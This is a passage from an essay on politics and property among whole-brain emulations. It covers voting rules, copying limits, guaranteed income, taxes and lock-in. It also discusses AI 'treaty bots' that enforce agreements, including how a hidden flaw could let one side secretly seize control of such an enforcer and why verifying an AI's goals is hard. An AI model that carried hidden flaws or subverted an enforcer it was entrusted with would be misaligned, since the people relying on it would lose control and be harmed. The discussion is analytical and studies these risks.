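| One vote each, free copying | 1,000,000 | 64,000 | 4,096,000 | 1 |
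| One vote per clan | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 | about a four-millionth |
| Votes fixed at the start of the year | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1/4,096 |
| Copying limited to one doubling a year | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 |

Under a rule that allows free copying, the clan that copies faster has more votes than all the humans after ten months. Under every other rule, the humans, who were there first, keep more than 99% of the votes.

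Giving each clan one vote protects humans because each human counts as a clan of one. Among emulations, it favours small clans over large ones and rewards anyone who can create new clans by scanning more people. It also forces early and later copies of the same founder to share a single vote, which the older copies might control.

A commenter in *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion about democracy among emulations, proposed the third rule, under which everyone who has a vote today keeps it and anyone who makes a copy splits the vote with the copy. Shulman and Bostrom mention a similar arrangement. Splitting votes removes the reason to copy for votes, but a newly scanned citizen would have as much say as 4,096 members of the faster clan combined. Britain had a milder version of this problem before 1832, when Old Sarum, a place with almost no residents, elected two members of parliament and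 the growing city of Manchester elected none. Parliament redistributed the seats only after years of protest and rioting.

A limit on copying lets every living emulation have a full vote, but it preserves the clans' relative sizes at the time the law took effect, so a clan that did most of its copying beforehand keeps its lead.

Another commenter suggested making new copies wait before they vote, as children do. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would live through eighteen subjective years in less than a week, so a wait measured in subjective time would hardly slow a determined clan. A wait of one calendar year would exclude all but one in 4,096 emulations if their numbers doubled every month.

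All these rules assume that officials can count people. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that democratic theory makes the same assumption, and that if AI systems could split, merge and return to earlier versions, there would be no clear answer to how many persons there are. Nobody knows how to merge emulations, but a clan could still store a member who voted against its wishes and replace her with an earlier copy. Officials would then have to decide whether the stored version keeps her vote.

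Humans would probably settle these questions first, perhaps by giving emulations no votes. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts what citizens would think ten years after the first digital mind is created. The median forecast was that half would support basic protection from harm and 30% would support civil rights beyond that. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that a dozen American states have considered bills since 2022 that would deny AI systems legal personhood in advance. If courts treated emulations as AI systems, such a law could take away a scanned person's property as well as her vote.

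Excluding emulations altogether would also do harm. One of the ten wrongs in Bradley and Saad's story of Emma is that she must obey laws and social rules she has no say in, while her makers discourage her from having political opinions. An early emulation would feel this more sharply than Emma, because the emulation would remember voting.

### Limits on copying, and the guaranteed income that needs them

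A guaranteed income could give newcomers a reason to keep the peace and would protect humans who had lost their wages, but it would also reward people for making copies. Suppose a government divides $2 billion a month equally among a million humans, so each gets $2,000. If emulations then qualify too, and each costs $100 a month to run, anyone who creates one can at first make a profit of $1,900 a month. Copying continues until there are 20 million recipients and the payment has fallen to $100. A clan of 1,000 emulations that doubled every month would bring the total to 20 million in a little over 14 months.

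A budget that grew with the economy would delay the fall. But as long as the payment exceeded the cost of running one more copy, somebody could profit by making it. Economists have long worried that population growth might eventually use up any welfare budget, but Bostrom and Shulman point out that, with digital minds, a safety net would need rules on reproduction even in the short run.

Shulman and Bostrom defend limits on reproduction by digital minds by imagining that humans could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes. Societies would surely restrict this, so similar restrictions on digital minds need not be discriminatory. They suggest either requiring parents to post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs or issuing a limited number of permits.

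The size of the bond depends heavily on economic growth. At $1 an hour, an emulation running at human speed costs $730 a month. A bond of $730 would cover that cost indefinitely if investments doubled every month, but it would have to be about $190,000 if they doubled every fifteen years. Even the smaller bond favours those who already have capital. An emulation whose wage is 1% above its running cost would need about seven months to save $730, including the returns on its savings, while an owner with $730,000 could create a thousand copies at once.

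Permits to copy emulations would favour whoever received them first. New York City limited the number of its taxis in 1937 and let owners sell their licences, known as medallions. By 2014 a medallion could sell for more than a million dollars, and that money went to earlier owners. Then drivers for Uber and similar services entered without medallions, and the price collapsed. Copying permits could make early clans rich in the same way, until someone found a way to copy without one.

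Hidden copying would be hard to stop without looking inside private computers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that has full access to a machine, reports only whether it found a crime, and then deletes its memories of the rest. Both sides could examine the inspector's code beforehand, but this would reassure them less if the inspector were an emulation, because nobody can determine a scanned person's loyalties from a map of their brain's connections.

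Lawmakers would also have to decide what happens to illegal copies, who have done nothing wrong. Bostrom and Shulman think the law might limit these copies' political power so that nobody gains by making them. A commenter in *Ideas wanted* warned that this could produce either a huge majority without rights or a huge underground population that the government brutally suppresses. Another proposed transferring all of the maker's property and rights to the illegal copy. But someone who regards the copy as herself might not mind the transfer, and a hundred copies made at once would each get a hundredth, which might be too little to live on.

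### Enforcers built by both sides

Incumbents would accept more newcomers if they could rely on the newcomers to keep their promises after becoming stronger. Bostrom and Shulman use the term "treaty bot" for a digital mind built to enforce an agreement. It could apply terms that courts find hard to judge, such as a promise of fair access to hardware, but for many agreements it would need at least human-level intelligence.

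Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how such an enforcer might work. Its makers would train an AI to understand a constitution and want to uphold it, then give it authority over the police and the army. They would store copies in several places so that nobody could easily destroy it. As the working copies learned and changed, the makers would reload the original to check that their goals had not changed. If the enforcer upheld a treaty between two powers, each power would also have to verify that all of the other's military and police machines obeyed it. That would require much better methods of reading an AI's goals from its internal workings.

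If it worked, an enforcer would solve the commitment problem. In the earlier example with two periods, incumbents who attack at once can expect 1.44 in total. They would prefer to keep 0.8 in each period, but newcomers who have grown strong can break the deal and leave them with 0.32 in the second. Suppose the enforcer has a probability q of holding the newcomers to the deal. The incumbents prefer peace when

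0.8 + 0.8q + 0.32(1 − q) > 1.44

which is true if q is more than two-thirds. An enforcer that is far from perfect could therefore still prevent this war.

The incumbents need more confidence in the enforcer if a hidden flaw could let the newcomers secretly take control of it and use it to seize everything. Failure would then leave the incumbents with nothing in the second period instead of 0.32, so they would need to be more than 80% confident in the enforcer.

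Bostrom and Shulman consider two ways to build this confidence. The two sides could build the enforcer together and make it transparent to both, but this fails if one side lacks the skill to notice what the other has hidden in it. Or the less skilled side could design the enforcer and the more skilled side inspect it, so that the side better able to hide a flaw has no opportunity to do so. This fails if the less skilled side can't build an enforcer that is capable enough.

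Biological humans would probably be the less skilled side in any treaty with fast emulations, and early emulations might be less skilled than later ones in a treaty between them. The less skilled side would therefore design the enforcer. An enforcer running at human speed could not police minds a thousand times faster, so humans would have to build one that thought faster than they could follow.

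Emulating someone both sides already trusted would avoid the need to design a mind, but her copies would all share any weakness in her file, as copied guards would. Neither side should own the hardware she runs on.

Enforcement also does little to settle the treaty's terms. Bostrom and Shulman note that each side may still hold out for more or use threats, and that the same tools would help companies form cartels and despots stay in power. Early clans could use a treaty bot to stop one another from selling hardware to newcomers. Cartels normally break down because each member gains by cheating, which protects outsiders, and a reliable enforcer would remove that protection. Newcomers who sign while they are weak may also accept terms that nobody can later undo. In the example, they expect only 0.16 if they are attacked, so almost any treaty looks better to them.

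### Provision for those who do not exist yet

Most later emulations could not take part in the original negotiations because they would not exist yet. Proposals for digital minds offer these later emulations little property. Bostrom and Shulman suggest minimum shares mainly for humans. For future minds, they propose rules against creating anyone who would have a bad life or whose wishes would conflict strongly with those of the existing population. They also suggest keeping copies of early AIs that developers had restricted for safety, so that society could compensate them later. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) add minimum standards for which minds anyone may create and a ban on simulating living people without their consent.

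These measures would prevent some misery but would not change who owns what. Forethought mentions treaties that need not be permanent. The other mechanisms that could open ownership or power to newcomers come from human institutions, where they have had mixed results.

A public fund could reserve a share of all property for newcomers. Alaska set up a fund with oil revenue in 1976. The state first planned to pay residents $50 for each year they had lived there since it became a state in 1959, up to $1,050. The Supreme Court struck this down in 1982, and Alaska has since paid the same amount to everyone who qualifies, including newborns. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the payments, which politicians have cut since 2016 to help balance the budget.

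A fund that owned a tenth of the world's computers could pay newcomers in the same way. Each payment would stay the same if the number of emulations grew as fast as the fund, but would shrink if it grew faster, so this scheme also needs a limit on copying.

Taxes could reduce old fortunes gradually. Inheritance tax depends on owners dying, but a trust can outlast everyone who set it up, so Britain charges many trusts up to 6% of their value above a threshold every ten years. In an economy that doubled monthly, ten years would be longer than the whole emulation era. If the charge came as often relative to growth as it does today, it would be due about every twenty days. After two years, an owner who paid the full 6% each time would have about 11% as much as one who paid nothing.

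Owners would try to avoid such a tax. The number of OECD countries with an annual tax on individuals' wealth fell from twelve in 1990 to four in 2017, partly because rich people could move their money and governments granted many exemptions. Emulation clans could move their files and shares even faster, but not their data centres or the land under them, so a tax on sites and machines would be harder to avoid.

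Expiry dates would force each generation to reconsider the rules. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson proposed that every law should lapse after 19 years. He thought the dead should not govern the living, and had calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive when a law passed would be dead by then. Emulations need not die, but if their numbers doubled monthly, newcomers would be half the population after a month. Jefferson's principle would then make laws expire after one calendar month, or 83 subjective years for emulations running at a thousand times human speed.

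Expiry dates have sometimes ended a privilege on schedule. The American constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and a ban took effect on the first day of that year. But slavery itself had no expiry date and lasted until 1865. In other cases legislators renew the rule, as Congress repeatedly did with surveillance powers that were due to lapse in 2005. When a rule is about to expire, legislators must decide again whether to keep it, which helps newcomers only if they have votes by then.

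Term limits could create the vacancies that death used to create. They are easy to evade when an officeholder can be replaced by a loyal substitute. In 2008 Vladimir Putin reached Russia's limit of two consecutive presidential terms, so he became prime minister while his ally Dmitry Medvedev was president, and he returned to the presidency in 2012. An emulation could hand her office to a copy of herself. The limit would only work if it covered her whole clan of copies, which would also bar young copies who disagreed with the old ones.

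### Many jurisdictions or one authority

Someone has to administer these rules, and Chomanski doubts that a single authority would do it well. If developers needed a licence to create emulations, for example, the officials issuing licences could favour friends or particular companies. Even honest officials might not know how emulations were being treated. Chomanski cites research on child protection that found mandatory reporting and official investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. Citizens of a democracy could challenge bad decisions, but Chomanski thinks few voters would bother to learn how emulations lived.

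Chomanski would rather let emulations buy protection from competing agencies. An agency would have a financial reason to look for emulations whose current protector was failing them, since each could become a customer. Emulations might also choose their citizenship, so that governments would compete for their taxes. People who expected to live on as emulations could sign a contract with an agency before being scanned.

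Chomanski calls these ideas schematic and assumes that emulations can earn an income. An emulation whose wage barely covered its running costs could afford very little protection, and an obsolete worker with no wage could afford none. Competition would therefore protect rich early emulations much better than poor later ones.

Leaving is also harder for an emulation than for a biological human, because if her employer keeps a copy, one version of her is still there. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a right to leave certain conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading copies that had objected to being reloaded. That would make competition more real, but it would need an authority that could enforce the ban in every jurisdiction, including the one she had left.

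Bostrom and Shulman argue that without regulation, competition would favor whatever reproduces best in the very short run, overriding the values of existing governments and voters. A limit on copying that covered only some jurisdictions would soon affect only a minority of emulations. Suppose 99% of emulations live where the law lets them double every two months, and 1% live where they double every month. After a little over 13 months, half of all emulations would live in the more permissive places.

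Competition between jurisdictions can also weaken rules against old wealth. American states long prevented owners from tying up property for much more than 21 years after the death of someone alive when they made the arrangement. South Dakota abolished its limit in 1983 and attracted trusts from elsewhere. Many other states then loosened theirs, with legislators paying the most attention to the people who could move the most money.

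One way to combine the two approaches would be for a common authority to set rules on copying limits, attacks and the right to leave, and allow competition over everything else. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar leave open whether humans and artificial persons should share one constitution or live as two peoples under a treaty, and whether a member of one could join the other. If early emulations could choose, many might join the humans, whose laws would be more likely to protect old property.

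### Protection that also fixes the first shares

The better any of these rules worked, the longer it could preserve a bad division of property or power. Researchers call this lock-in, meaning that an arrangement persists because the burden of changing it outweighs what the people able to change it would gain. Forethought defines lock-in more broadly, as any case in which the long-run outcome becomes much less uncertain after some event. This includes cases where rulers could easily change course but never want to.

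One reason to expect this is that rulers would never die. Another is that designers could give new minds whatever values they liked, whereas people in power have never fully controlled what the next generation believed. Forethought cites the physicist Max Planck's remark that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them, and suggests that moral progress may work the same way. With emulation, the older people would not die, and employers could keep out new opinions by copying only people who already agreed with them.

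Forethought also warns about "lock-in escape velocity", where a government that can keep power for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. Early clans likewise would not need a permanent constitution to keep their position, because three months of control over who could buy hardware might be enough to secure the next six.

Even good security has this effect. Forethought points out that if defenders have a strong advantage, the first division of resources can last indefinitely. In the earlier bargaining example, newcomers who held a tenth of everything stood to gain by fighting because they had a 40% chance of winning. If that chance falls to 10%, they can expect only 0.08 from a fight, so they keep the peace but still have only a tenth.

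The case for firm guarantees is that people who might lose everything at the next vote have a reason to attack before it. Biological humans and slow, retired emulations would also need protection from the rapid upheavals described earlier, so Bostrom and Shulman want that protection to be extremely stable. But they also advise against making too many specific permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove the will to reverse them.

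Both pieces of advice can be right if they apply to different rules. A ban on killing, enslaving or secretly copying people protects newcomers as much as incumbents, and would be worth making very hard to repeal. A promise that the first clans will own half the world's computers forever protects only those clans. Property is the difficult case, because a law that lets newcomers tax away an early clan's fortune could also let them take a human's pension. A permanent guarantee of a modest amount for each person, with anything above it taxable, would protect the pension while still letting newcomers tax the fortune.

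A guarantee for the lifetime of every human now alive would end within about 120 calendar years, but emulations running at a thousand times human speed would live under it for about 120,000 subjective years. A lifetime guarantee for early emulations might never end. These emulations could accept a fixed term instead, but they would have less reason than humans to consider it generous.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest another safeguard with the same drawback. Before a digital mind changes its values, an earlier saved version could observe the effects and approve or veto the change. This would help someone whom an employer or a cult had pressured into becoming more loyal, but it would also let a version of her from before the emulation era veto what she had since learned.

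Reopening the rules is also dangerous. If each renewal of the constitution carried a 1% risk of ending in a violent seizure of power, renewing it once each calendar year would carry a risk of just under 10% over ten years. If emulations running at a thousand times human speed insisted on a renewal every twenty subjective years, there would be fifty each calendar year, and the risk would reach 39% in the first year. A permanent constitution would avoid this risk, but it might have, say, a 30% chance of containing an important mistake, which would then last indefinitely.

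How a rule expires also affects the risk of conflict. A law that gave newcomers control of half the data centres on a single day could raise their chance of winning a fight so sharply that, in Powell's model, the early clans would attack first. Transferring a few data centres at a time would let both sides adjust the division of property at each step. The early clans would then have less reason to fight, but more opportunities to stop the transfer halfway.
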